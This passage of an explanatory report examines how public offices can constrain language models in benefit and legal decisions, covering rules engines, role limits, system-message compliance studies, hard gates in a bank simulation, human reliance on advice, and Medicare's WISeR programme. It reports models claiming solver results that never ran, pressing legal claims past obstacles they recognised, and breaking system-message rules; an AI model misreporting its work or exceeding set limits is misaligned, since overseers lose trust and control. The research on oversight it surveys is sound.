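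An office can keep the judgement out of the code by having staff enter it in a field. Staff decide whether a kettle is faulty, and the program applies the one-year limit and caps the refund. Wang and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a more ambitious version in which the solver finds the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle a question, and a lawyer accepts or rejects them.

#### Keeping the code current

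When laws change, a program keeps applying the old ones until somebody updates it. A state official quoted in Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a report on US food and health benefits, described updating the code of older systems as "a scramble". Building a system can also be expensive and slow. The US tax authority's free filing system cost $16 million and took more than two years, according to Han and colleagues.

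*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* found that applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the US returns it examined. Always using the newest document would also cause errors, because the official amounts for a tax year come out in the autumn before it begins, so a program run in November would apply next year's amounts.

The relevant change may also be outside the main text of the law. South Korea introduced new size limits for small and medium-sized firms in 2015, but a transitional clause let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until the end of March 2018. Adding that clause to a program raised its agreement with companies' own reports from 83–86% to 89–90%.

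Models make a program easier to update, since GPT-6 wrote a nearly correct set of tax forms in one pass, but each update still needs new test cases. Han and colleagues relied on OpenTaxSolver, which its programmers had already updated for 2025, and a benefits office may have no such package. A model that decides claims directly also needs the current law, but staff can supply it by putting a new document in the prompt.

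#### Errors moved into extraction

The model can still misread the case under this design, and the engine makes those errors look authoritative. But the facts the model extracts are easier to check than a finished decision. A clerk can compare "children: 0" with a letter in seconds, without working through the regulations.

*Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes a system for sentencing in traffic cases in which the model must attach the exact source passage to every fact it extracts, and a person must confirm the facts before the program applies the sentencing guidelines. In the housing example, the quoted passage would show the clerk that the 0 came from the February form. The clerk also needs to know which documents the model used, because a quotation can't reveal a fact that the model overlooked.

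#### Models that write their own code

A current model may write and run a short program for a claim without being told to, but the program would be new each time, so a separate engine may still be useful. Jurayj and colleagues tested a similar approach, model-written rules, and GPT-5 got 53 cases right, compared with 86 when it used rules and examples that people had prepared. GPT-6's results suggest that this gap has narrowed, at least for tax forms. But running code doesn't help an agent that has chosen the wrong rules, as the best agent in RuleTrek often did.

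A model may also present a result as the output of a program that never ran. Wang and colleagues asked their five models to report what the solver would conclude, then ran the solver themselves. The models gave conclusions that the solver did not support in 15% to 53% of cases, although the highest figure falls to 29% when invalid inputs are excluded. An office should take the program's answer directly from the program's output.

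### Which tasks suit the design

The design suits decisions that follow from amounts, dates and categories under detailed written rules, such as those on tax, means-tested benefits and refund time limits. It is most worthwhile when one version of the rules covers many cases, because the same code, once written and tested, can decide them all. Two examples are the engine that Simpson and colleagues used, whose rules a model had helped to write, and the tax rules that an accountant checked for DAPLab.

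Having a model extract the facts and a program decide helps little when reading the case is most of the decision. No formula determines which team should get a support ticket or whether an earlier judgment supports an argument, so the only field worth extracting would be the answer.

Many tasks fall in between. A benefits office might have the program apply the income and savings limits, while a caseworker decides whether two people who share a flat are living as a couple. The program then takes the caseworker's answer as one more field, and the office can record who supplied it.

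## Restricting a model's role by instruction and by software

When a rules engine decides the claims, the model only has to fill in the fields. The system still needs a role restriction, which is a limit on what a model may do in a decision, to stop the model from doing more, such as refusing a claimant itself or changing a record outside its task. An office can write this limit into the prompt or build the system so that the model cannot exceed it.

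### Four roles in a decision

Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026), in *Who Does What?*, reviewed 113 papers on decisions that people make with the help of a language model. They identified 17 roles for the model and placed them on a scale from human control to AI control. For a benefits office, most of these roles fall into four groups:

- An extractor turns documents into data for a later step. The study calls this a "data processor" and puts it near the human end of the scale.
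- An adviser gives a view before a person decides, for example as a second opinion. In a stricter version, the "implicit reasoner", the model raises relevant points but must not recommend an answer.
- An explainer gives the reasons for a decision that it or another system has made.
- A decider gives the answer itself.

A model used to extract facts stays within that role if it can write only to listed fields and none of those fields contains the decision. The second condition is easy to miss because a field that looks factual, such as "Living as a couple: yes or no", can settle a claim. A model that fills in that field is partly making the decision.

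A model stays an adviser if its text has no effect until a person enters a decision. If that person always follows the advice, however, the model is the decider in practice. An implicit reasoner is harder to restrict because ordinary software can't reliably detect a recommendation in free text. A model stays an explainer if the decision is on record before the model starts writing and the model can't edit that record. When the model is the decider, the office can only limit which cases the model receives and which of its answers take effect without review.

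In 48 of the 113 papers, the model had at least two of the 17 roles, and the most common pair was predicting an outcome and explaining that prediction. An office that calls its system an adviser should therefore check what else the system does.

#### How the role affects the answer

Chappidi and colleagues also tested whether the assigned role changes a model's answers. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 100 reports of lung scans and asked whether each showed a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Half the patients had one. The researchers excluded every report that mentioned an embolism by name, to keep only the harder cases.

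Accuracy ranged from 87% to 95%, depending on the role the prompt gave the model. When the model gave a second opinion, the prompt included a doctor's view. The model missed 10 of the 50 clots when told that the doctor had found no clot, and five when told that the doctor had found one. Its answer changed on six reports, each time to match the doctor. These are small differences in one model, and most pairs of roles did not differ significantly. But an office that wants an independent second opinion can avoid the problem by having the software withhold the caseworker's view until the model has answered.

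The explainer role had a more serious weakness. The researchers told the model that another system had made a positive prediction, then that it had made a negative one, and asked for an explanation each time. For one report, the model cited the same small defect in both explanations, first as a sign of a clot and then as possibly too slight to confirm one. In some other cases, it pointed out a likely error in the prediction. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence that the decision it explains was right.

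### Limits by instruction

The simplest way to restrict a model is to tell it what not to do. Developers usually put these rules in the system message, which applies to the whole conversation and is supposed to override the user's messages when they conflict.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested conflicts between system and user instructions using simple formatting rules. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six such pairs of rules and ran each combination twice, swapping which rule was in the system message, for a total of 1,200 conflicts.

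Given only one rule, the six models followed it 75% to 91% of the time. When rules conflicted, they followed the system message in only 9.6% (Qwen-7B) to 45.8% (GPT-4o mini) of cases on average. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped, but GPT-4o still reached only 64% on short prompts, a gain of 17 points. These models are now old, and models may follow a rule about who can refuse a claim more or less often than a rule about sentence counts.

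#### Newer measurements

Later models have scored much higher. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), from the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 499 conflicts between system and user messages. The system message prevailed in 84.6% of cases on average. The rate was 98.3% for GPT-5.4, 93.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.4% for Qwen 3 235B. The two tests are too different to show how much models have improved, partly because a model could often pass *IH-Benchmark* by refusing the user's request.

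The averages over all 32 configurations varied a great deal with the kind of rule:

| Rule in the system message | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Keep to the permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% |
| Use a tool only on permitted targets or with permitted settings | 91.5% |
| Do not use one particular tool | 89.5% |
| Do not use any tool except those listed | 70.4% |
| Keep specified details from a record in the answer | 68.7% |
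| Do not use any tool | 53.2% |

Models most often broke the rule against using tools, which is also the easiest rule to enforce with software, because an office can leave the tools unconnected. A rule to keep important details in an answer is harder to enforce. Software can check for details it already has on record, such as a case number, but it would miss an important fact that nobody listed.

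Better wording also helps models follow a rule. On 99 scenarios, McCauley and colleagues found that average compliance rose from 78.3% with a plain rule to 93.2% with one that also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. A third version, which also prescribed the exact refusal, scored 85.0%. Models passed that version only if they both kept the rule and used the prescribed refusal, so the lower score doesn't show that they broke the rule more often.

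Text that a model reads while working can also sway it. The models resisted conflicting instructions in material returned by a tool only 69.6% of the time on average.

#### When the system message makes things worse

A model can become less likely to follow a rule when a developer moves it into the system message. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models that anyone can download and run on 41 pairs of conflicting rules about format, style and content. Every model followed the rules at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the rules conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10% to 96%.

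To measure the system message's effect, the researchers also put both rules in the user message and counted how often each model followed the first one over the second. Moving the first rule to the system message made three models, including Gemma-4-31B, follow it 19 to 45 percentage points more often. Three others, two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, followed it 15 to 29 points less often. The remaining two showed little difference.

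Balp-Straffon and colleagues then examined the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that followed the system message least. Using the activity just before the reply, a simple classifier predicted which rule the model would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier that saw only the type of conflict and the style of the prompts. By changing the internal activity directly, the researchers raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts. This intervention requires access to the model's internals, and the model still did not follow the system message reliably.

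The order of instructions also affects which one a model follows. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models up to five conflicting instructions on matters such as where to save a file or which tool to call first, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies. When a later instruction conflicted with an operator's rule at the start of the system message, every Qwen model usually followed the later instruction. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank instructions by source, mostly followed the operator when they acted at all.

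In tasks that involved calling a tool or saving a file, every model followed the same rule over a conflicting instruction less often when the rule was a system message than when it was a user message with a label naming the operator. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. Stating a priority for each instruction did not fully solve the problem either. Even with only two priority levels, the results ruled out, for every model, that the priorities were followed in 95% of usable replies.

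An operator also can't count on the model to report a conflict. Laddha and colleagues found that when two instructions conflicted and the model followed one, at most 2.9% of replies mentioned the conflict or hedged. They searched for typical phrases, so they may have missed some warnings, but Geng and colleagues had also found that models rarely mentioned a conflict.

None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, which may follow system messages more closely. The percentages also apply only to conflicts. In the test by McCauley and colleagues, models passed 96.6% of the cases where the user asked for nothing forbidden. An office whose claimants never write to the model directly may see few conflicts. But even at GPT-5.4's rate, a system would break its rules about 17 times in 1,000 conflicts like those in the test.

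#### Limits that a model recognises and crosses

A role can also lead a model to exceed a limit even when no user makes a conflicting request. Jiang (2026), in *Acting Past the Boundary*, studied models instructed to act as legal counsel. In each case, a legal position looked arguable, but something ruled it out. In an invented example, a tenant has a strong claim for repairs but has already signed a settlement giving up that claim.

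Jiang asked the models about such obstacles both neutrally and with the model acting as counsel. This distinguishes a model that fails to notice the settlement from one that recognises it but presses the claim anyway as the tenant's lawyer. Across different models and prompts, the models systematically recognised such obstacles when asked neutrally but still pressed the claim as counsel.

More legal knowledge would help a model that overlooks the settlement, but not one that already recognises it. This resembles the poker test, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the right rule and then broke it. An office that has a model write appeals for claimants could ask the neutral question ("Does anything rule out this appeal?") in a separate call and have software hold the case if the answer is yes. Jiang's results don't show how well this would work, and it would depend on the model answering the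 neutral question correctly.

### Hard gates in a simulated bank

A hard gate is a coded condition that decides a case regardless of the model's output. In *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026), De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González of the bank Santander's AI laboratory compared a written policy with a system built around hard gates.

They generated 300 artificial cases of five kinds, such as credit approvals and fraud alerts. Each had a risk score from 0 to 1, an amount, a score for how complete the information was, and up to five warning flags. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, had to approve the case, approve it with conditions, escalate it, defer it or decline it, and give reasons. In the first set-up, it received the policy as a system message and applied it alone. The second added these gates:

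| Condition | Decision |
|---|---|
| Risk above 0.9 and a sanctions flag | Decline |
| Risk above 0.85 and at least three flags | Escalate |
| Amount above $1 million and risk above 0.7 | Escalate |
| Completeness below 0.15 | Defer |
| Money-laundering flag and risk above 0.7 | Decline |
| Insider flag | Escalate |
| At least two of the sanctions, money-laundering and insider flags, and risk above 0.6 | Decline |
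| Completeness below 0.3 | Defer, or escalate if risk is above 0.7 |

Software checked the first seven conditions before calling the model, and the first match decided the case. It applied the last condition after the model answered and replaced the answer if necessary.

In the second set-up, software also rejected reasons that were too short or repetitive, and escalated the case after two failed retries. It had the model score three candidate decisions drawn up in advance, so the model could not leave one out, and kept the random number behind those candidates hidden until the scoring was over.

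#### What improved

The researchers repeated the comparison with higher risk scores, missing information, and cases moved close to the gates' thresholds. A deferral is "empty" if its reasons scored too low on specific details or on explanation. One example is a note that the case needs further review because it is complex.

| Cases | Accuracy, written policy | Accuracy, with gates | Empty deferrals, written policy | Empty deferrals, with gates |
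|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 91% | 27% | 7% |
| Higher risk scores | 42% | 87% | 50% | 14% |
| Missing information | 33% | 39% | 45% | 9% |
| Near the thresholds | 34% | 64% | 47% | 26% |

The paper attributes the improvement to taking clear-cut decisions away from the model, but this can explain at most 33 points of the 49-point rise in accuracy. The gates decided 33% of the original cases, so they could have added 33 points only if the model had previously got all of these wrong and the gates got them all right.

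The model must therefore also have improved on the cases it still decided, from at most 63% right to at least 86%. The other three mechanisms may have helped, but the study doesn't show which. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González ran versions with one feature removed at a time, but none removed the gates entirely, and they didn't publish accuracy for these versions.

The answer key makes the accuracy figures even harder to interpret. A program generated the reference answers from risk thresholds, flags and completeness, which the gates also use. A gate with rules similar to the program's will agree with the answer key, just as the Eligibility Module agreed with its own rule files. The researchers also describe about 60% of the cases as legitimately ambiguous, so it is hard to defend a single right answer for each.

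#### The model's own deferrals

In the second set-up, about 41% of the deferrals the model wrote itself were empty, compared with 27% under the written policy. The overall rate of empty deferrals still fell to 7%, because the gates added many deferrals with a standard text and the researchers gave all of these a perfect score without running them through the checklist they used for the model's.

The 27% is also uncertain because the model seldom deferred under the written policy. The published margin of error is consistent with three empty deferrals out of about 11. The drop from 27% to 7% on the original cases was not statistically significant (p = 0.162), though the drop on the cases with missing information was.

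The standard text still has the practical advantage of showing the reviewer why a case stopped and what would let it continue. For example, it states that completeness is 0.112 and the minimum is 0.15. A program can guarantee that the reviewer gets this information for every case that a gate defers.

#### Missing information

Accuracy with the gates fell to 39% when the researchers lowered each case's completeness score and removed one or two flags. This doesn't show that the gates decided badly, because the reference answers were still based on the full files. If approval was correct for the full file and the gate deferred the incomplete one, the deferral counted as an error, though a careful bank employee might have done the same.

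Gates can act only on the data they receive. The insider gate escalates every case with an insider flag, but if someone deletes the flag, the same case passes that gate. In a benefits system, a gate that sends every care leaver's claim to a specialist would miss a claim if nobody had recorded the claimant's time in care.

The gates also did not make the model's own decisions more consistent. In a further test, the researchers presented each case differently without changing its numbers. Decisions changed in 33% of cases under the written policy and 26% with the gates. Since a gate uses only the data, all the changes with the gates must have come from the two-thirds of cases that the model still decided. The model therefore changed its decision in about 39% of those cases.

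The study tested one model from 2024 on invented cases. But the argument for hard gates does not depend on the study's accuracy figures, because a gate is ordinary code that works the same way whichever model the office uses.

### What software can and cannot fix

Software can control which data reach the model, which fields the model may write and which of its outputs have any effect, but not how the model interprets a case or what it leaves out.

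Limits on which records a model can see have to apply before the model runs. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025), a blog post about access control, distinguishes permission from instruction. One component checks whether a user may see a record, another retrieves only the permitted records, and the prompt comes afterwards. If a prompt tells the model to summarise only the documents the user is allowed to see, the forbidden documents may already be in the model's input, and keeping them private then depends on the model following the instruction.

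The table applies these limits to an invented benefits office.

| Role | Data the model receives | What it may write | When the output takes effect | What software cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | This claimant's documents | Income, children and savings, each with a source page | After a format check, when the rules engine uses the fields | Whether the model takes the number of children from an old form or a newer letter |
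| Adviser | The documents and regulations, but not the caseworker's first view | A note to the caseworker | Never directly, because only the caseworker can enter a decision | Whether the note mentions an exemption that applies |
| Explainer | The recorded decision, the engine's reason and the fields | The text around a fixed sentence that states the decision | After software confirms that the fixed sentence is unchanged | Whether the text makes the reason clear or misleading |
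| Decider | Claims that no hard gate has settled | "Grant", "refuse" or "refer" | At once for grants below £200 a month, and after staff review for everything else | Whether the model grants the right claims |

The office has to enforce the limits in the middle columns through account permissions and code, because repeating them in a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. The extractor's account can open one claim and write three fields, and it has no access to payments. If the adviser writes "I have granted this claim" in its note, the claim stays open. If the decider answers "refuse", the software puts the file in a caseworker's queue, so someone sees a wrong refusal before it can reach the claimant.

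These limits work only if the code and settings that enforce them are correct. A developer who gives all four roles the same account to save time removes most of the limits, even if the prompts stay the same.

#### Errors inside the permitted role

A model can make every error in the last column without exceeding its permissions. The extractor that copied "children: 0" from the February form, for instance, wrote only to a field it was allowed to fill in.

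Stricter output requirements let software catch some of these errors. If the office requires a separate value for the number of children from every document that mentions the household, the model should record 0 for the form and 1 for the letter, and a program can flag the difference. The model can still overlook the letter's mention of the daughter, though. For an adviser, the office could list the common exemptions and require an answer on each, but it would still depend on the model to notice unusual ones.

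The role named in a prompt may also affect what a model leaves out. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) tests this by having a model summarise judicial decisions with a prompt that mentions a legal role, such as judge, prosecutor or attorney, and examining which facts and reasoning the summary includes. A benefits office could run the same kind of comparison on old files by requesting one summary for the caseworker and another for the claimant's representative, then looking for facts that appear in only one and that the other reader would have missed.

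Restricting the data can also exclude information the model needs. An extractor that receives only the latest payslip can't copy an outdated figure from the February form, but it can't use a letter saying that the claimant lost her job the week after the payslip either.

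## Whether the person in charge still decides

If a caseworker agrees with a model's advice almost every time, that alone doesn't show whether she read each file and found the advice sound or signed without looking.

In a hypothetical example, the person in charge must grant or refuse 1,000 claims. The model gives wrong advice on 50 of them. She catches 10 of these errors and signs off on the other 40. She also overturns 15 correct recommendations.

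| | Caseworker followed it | Caseworker overturned it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 935 | 15 | 950 |
| Advice wrong | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| All claims | 975 | 25 | 1,000 |

The reviewer overturned 20% of the model's wrong recommendations and only 1.6% of its right ones, so she could tell them apart to some extent. She caught 10 errors, whereas overturning 25 claims at random would have caught one or two. But right recommendations were 19 times as common as wrong ones, so she also overturned 15 that were right. The office ended up with 55 wrong decisions, five more than if it had followed the model every time. On yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer reduces errors only if she overturns more wrong recommendations than right ones.

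An office therefore needs to know how often the person in charge rejects the model's wrong advice and how often they reject its right advice. If they rarely reject wrong advice, the model is deciding in practice. If they often reject right advice, the office is losing useful help, as happened in the NOHARM study when many physicians left out sound recommendations from GPT-5.4.

### How to measure reliance on advice

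To calculate these rates, the office must know which advice was wrong. It can find out by rechecking a random sample of claims, as it does for cases the system decides alone, but the sample must be large because wrong advice is rare. Estimating a 20% catch rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 pieces of wrong advice. If 5% of the advice is wrong, the office would have to recheck about 1,200 claims to find that many.

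Planting test files with deliberately wrong advice is cheaper, provided software stops the results from reaching a claimant. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, because a caseworker who notices an income of £195,000 on a housing claim may still miss an exemption the model left out.

The time spent on each case can show that a proper review was impossible. If a file takes ten minutes to read and the caseworker signs most recommendations within one minute, she hasn't checked the facts in those cases. The office can work out before it starts whether staff will have enough time. Reading 1,000 such files takes about 167 hours, so if the rota allows 40 hours, most files will go unread however conscientious the staff are. A long review doesn't prove that the caseworker read the file, because she may have spent the time reading the model's reasons.

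The most informative record is the decision a person makes before seeing the advice. Suppose the caseworker's first decision differs from the advice on 80 of the 1,000 claims, and her final decision differs on 25. The advice then changed her mind on at least 55 claims, and comparing those with the reference answers shows how often the change was an improvement. Deciding first on every claim would take up much of the time the model was meant to save, but a random sample is enough for measurement.

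### Explanations that persuade

An office might hope that a written explanation of a model's recommendation would give the reviewer something to check. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) first described an experiment that tested this at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects that tackle social problems. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-expert screeners evaluated 48 submissions to a 2024 competition on health equity. The experiment compared people who worked alone, people who saw a language model's recommendation, and people who saw the same recommendation with a written explanation. An independent panel of experts supplied the reference answers.

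*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in the 2026 version of the paper, recommendations alone improved the screeners' decisions. Adding explanations made the screeners follow the model more often but did not improve their decisions. They became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, so they rejected more submissions that the panel would have advanced. The researchers conclude that the screeners relied on persuasive text instead of doing their own checking.

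Wright gives no effect sizes and describes all 228 people as experienced, although about two-thirds were non-experts. The panel's judgement of an early-stage project may also turn out to be wrong. Still, the result matters for a benefits office, where a wrong refusal is the error most likely to hurt a claimant.

#### Skin lesions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* that the effect of explanations depends on who reads them. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a new title. In the first part, 623 people without medical training each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma (a skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. An image-recognition model gave its own answer for each photograph, and was right on ten and wrong on two.

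The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four kinds of help. Some saw only the model's answer and its confidence. Others got a heat map of the areas that influenced the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how each kind of help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Help | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Overall |
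|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Accuracy rose from 69.7% without the model to 75.8% with it. Written explanations were best overall because the model was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same at other accuracy levels, explanations would beat the bare answer whenever the model was right more than about 58% of the time. An office could therefore use explanations to improve its average accuracy while making its staff worse at catching the model's errors. The extra loss from explanations when the model was wrong was statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the overall differences between the kinds of help were not.

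#### Physicians

In the second part, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task: naming up to three diagnoses for each of 12 cases from an image alone. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The model's advice, which was right in about 79% of cases, raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points when the model gave only its answer and 17.7 points when it included a written explanation, but this difference could be due to chance.

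Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time and had little accuracy to lose. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis would not have changed their accuracy. The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who relied on the model more than the physicians did, which suggests that expertise plays a part.

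The physicians also ignored a lot of correct advice. Even with help, their first diagnosis was right only about a third of the time. One of their three diagnoses was right in about 60% of cases, so many of them seem to have listed the model's answer second or third. Written explanations did help in one way, by bringing the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

In both parts of the study, half of the participants decided before seeing the advice and half saw it first. Final accuracy was about the same either way. Xu and colleagues still recommend deciding first, because more participants deferred completely when the advice came first, meaning they were never right when the model was wrong. Among physicians who got written explanations, the share who deferred completely was 19 points higher when the advice came first. But the study split its 153 physicians into eight groups of about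 19, so this is a difference of three or four people. A physician who ignored the advice could also easily be counted as deferring completely, since each saw only two or three wrong answers from the model and would probably have missed those cases anyway. The study therefore offers little evidence that deciding first improves the outcome, though an early decision is still needed to measure how much advice sways people.

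#### When explanations help

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report a contrary result for physicians. Step-by-step explanations of a language model's reasoning raised diagnostic accuracy by 7.2% compared with output without an explanation (p = 0.040). They also did better than a format that listed alternative diagnoses. One possible reason is that a doctor can check each step against the case, while a fluent summary contains less to check.

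The person reading an explanation must also want to know what it contains. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played a lender who used a model's predictions of default. When explanations showed that the model penalized women or borrowers who were not White, participants overrode its profit-maximizing recommendation more often. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations.

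### Legal tests of human involvement

#### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

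Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018, an organization can't escape the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by adding a signature. The guidelines require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman whose loan application had failed wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to a consumer with a poor score.

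The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, the duty of those who make such decisions to explain their method would not apply to the agency. The bank usually couldn't explain the agency's method because it didn't know it.

The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, but it shows why an office should calculate agreement separately for grants and refusals. A good score did not guarantee a loan, so an average over all applications would have hidden how closely the banks followed bad scores. The screeners at MIT Solve also followed the model most often when it recommended rejection.

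SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies. When a benefits office runs its own model, the question is more directly whether the caseworker really takes part in the decision. How she has responded when the model's advice was wrong would be good evidence.

#### The AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The organization using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

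These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 22 applies in the meantime.

Article 14 also sets no minimum for how often overseers must catch errors. A caseworker with an "overturn" button, training and full authority could meet much of what the article requires and still miss 40 of 50 errors.

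#### US administrative law

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American courts set aside federal agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. In *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese argues that under this test the US environmental regulator could not lower its ozone limit just because ChatGPT recommended a number and gave plausible reasons, and that it would have to examine the health evidence and the alternatives itself.

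Coglianese doesn't think the law forbids relying on a model. For repeated, specific tasks, an agency can show that the model performs as intended by comparing its results with real outcomes or human decisions, but a one-off policy choice offers no such track record. He argues that an agency that refused to use a tool proven better than people would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily.

Benefit claims are repeated tasks, so on this view a measured error rate could help justify using a model. The European rules put more weight on a person's ability to intervene. A highly accurate system that nobody really supervises might therefore be easier to justify under the American test than under Article 22. In either place, a claimant would still need to be told the reasons for a refusal.

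### Medicare's prior-authorization programme

In January 2026, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) launched a programme called WISeR in six states. It applies to 13 services, such as implanted nerve stimulators, under Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Doctors can ask a private company to confirm in advance that Medicare will pay for one of these services. If they don't ask, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

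The companies use AI in these reviews, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out that the public knows little about their systems. Some may not be language models, so the programme is mainly a test of human review.

#### The role on paper

According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency wants to automate approvals wherever possible, but a refusal "cannot be performed solely by technology". This arrangement resembles a benefits system that pays small grants at once and sends every refusal to a caseworker.

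CMS states in the same answers that a licensed clinician, not a machine, makes any recommendation to refuse. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), however, the company first determines that a request fails the coverage criteria. One of its clinicians must then review the request and "confirm that it does not meet Medicare coverage criteria" before the company issues the refusal. A clinician who follows this procedure may be starting from a proposed refusal, much like the participants in the skin study who saw the advice first.

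Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the companies also receive a share of the spending that a valid refusal avoids. They lose the payment if the refusal is overturned on appeal, and they get at most one payment per patient and service. Poor scores for accuracy and timeliness reduce the payment by only 5% to 10%, according to records EFF obtained. Individual clinicians may feel less pressure to refuse because the payments go to the companies. But Chan's lenders show that a financial stake can make people avoid information that might change their decision.

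#### What the records show

EFF sued CMS for records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages in October. Two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months of the experiment, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These totals don't show how many refusals were wrong, since CMS chose services it considers prone to fraud and waste.

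Other records describe a chaotic start. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS a month before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, so its reviewers had nothing to overrule in that period.

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. In one, CMS told Virtix it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS requires a detailed explanation in every refusal letter, so a blank one breaks its rules. CMS later made Virtix submit an improvement plan, but the law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that this was because the company missed its 72-hour deadlines. The plan is therefore not evidence about the accuracy of Virtix's AI.

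Healthcare Dive reports EFF's claim, based on a *Washington Post* article, that 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a human reviewed them. If both figures cover the same requests, people reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or about 58%. The reviewers would then be using their own judgment, and the first stage would be refusing many valid requests. But CMS requires a clinician to review any refusal before it goes out, so the 62% may instead be the approval rate before doctors resubmitted their requests with more documents.

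Sources disagree even about who makes the final decision. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies for certain claims. The Congressional Record (2026) reprints the office's finding that the notice was a rule CMS had to submit to Congress. An engineer quoted by Think Global Health claims that CMS employees make the final determinations and that the technology plays little or no role.

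#### The agency's reply

The safeguards CMS cites are that doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician, patients keep their rights of appeal, and the agency audits the companies' decisions. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) notes that CMS gave this account before EFF's October release, so it doesn't address the newest records. EFF's concerns include whether reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software.

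In their replies, the companies mostly blamed the rushed start. Zyter, the company for Arizona, told CMS that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical review. Hanson adds that the letters don't establish that any patient lost necessary care, and that CMS was doing what a regulator should when it set deadlines and threatened to withhold payment.

EFF's list of the released records includes audit procedures, quality measures and data on delays, but no figures for how often clinicians overruled the software or how long they spent on each case. CMS's audits check whether the companies' determinations match the coverage criteria. Such an audit would find the invented caseworker's 55 wrong decisions, but not that the model gave her wrong advice 50 times and she followed it 40 times. To measure that, CMS would have to require each company to record the software's finding before the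 clinician opens the file, then the clinician's decision and the time it took.
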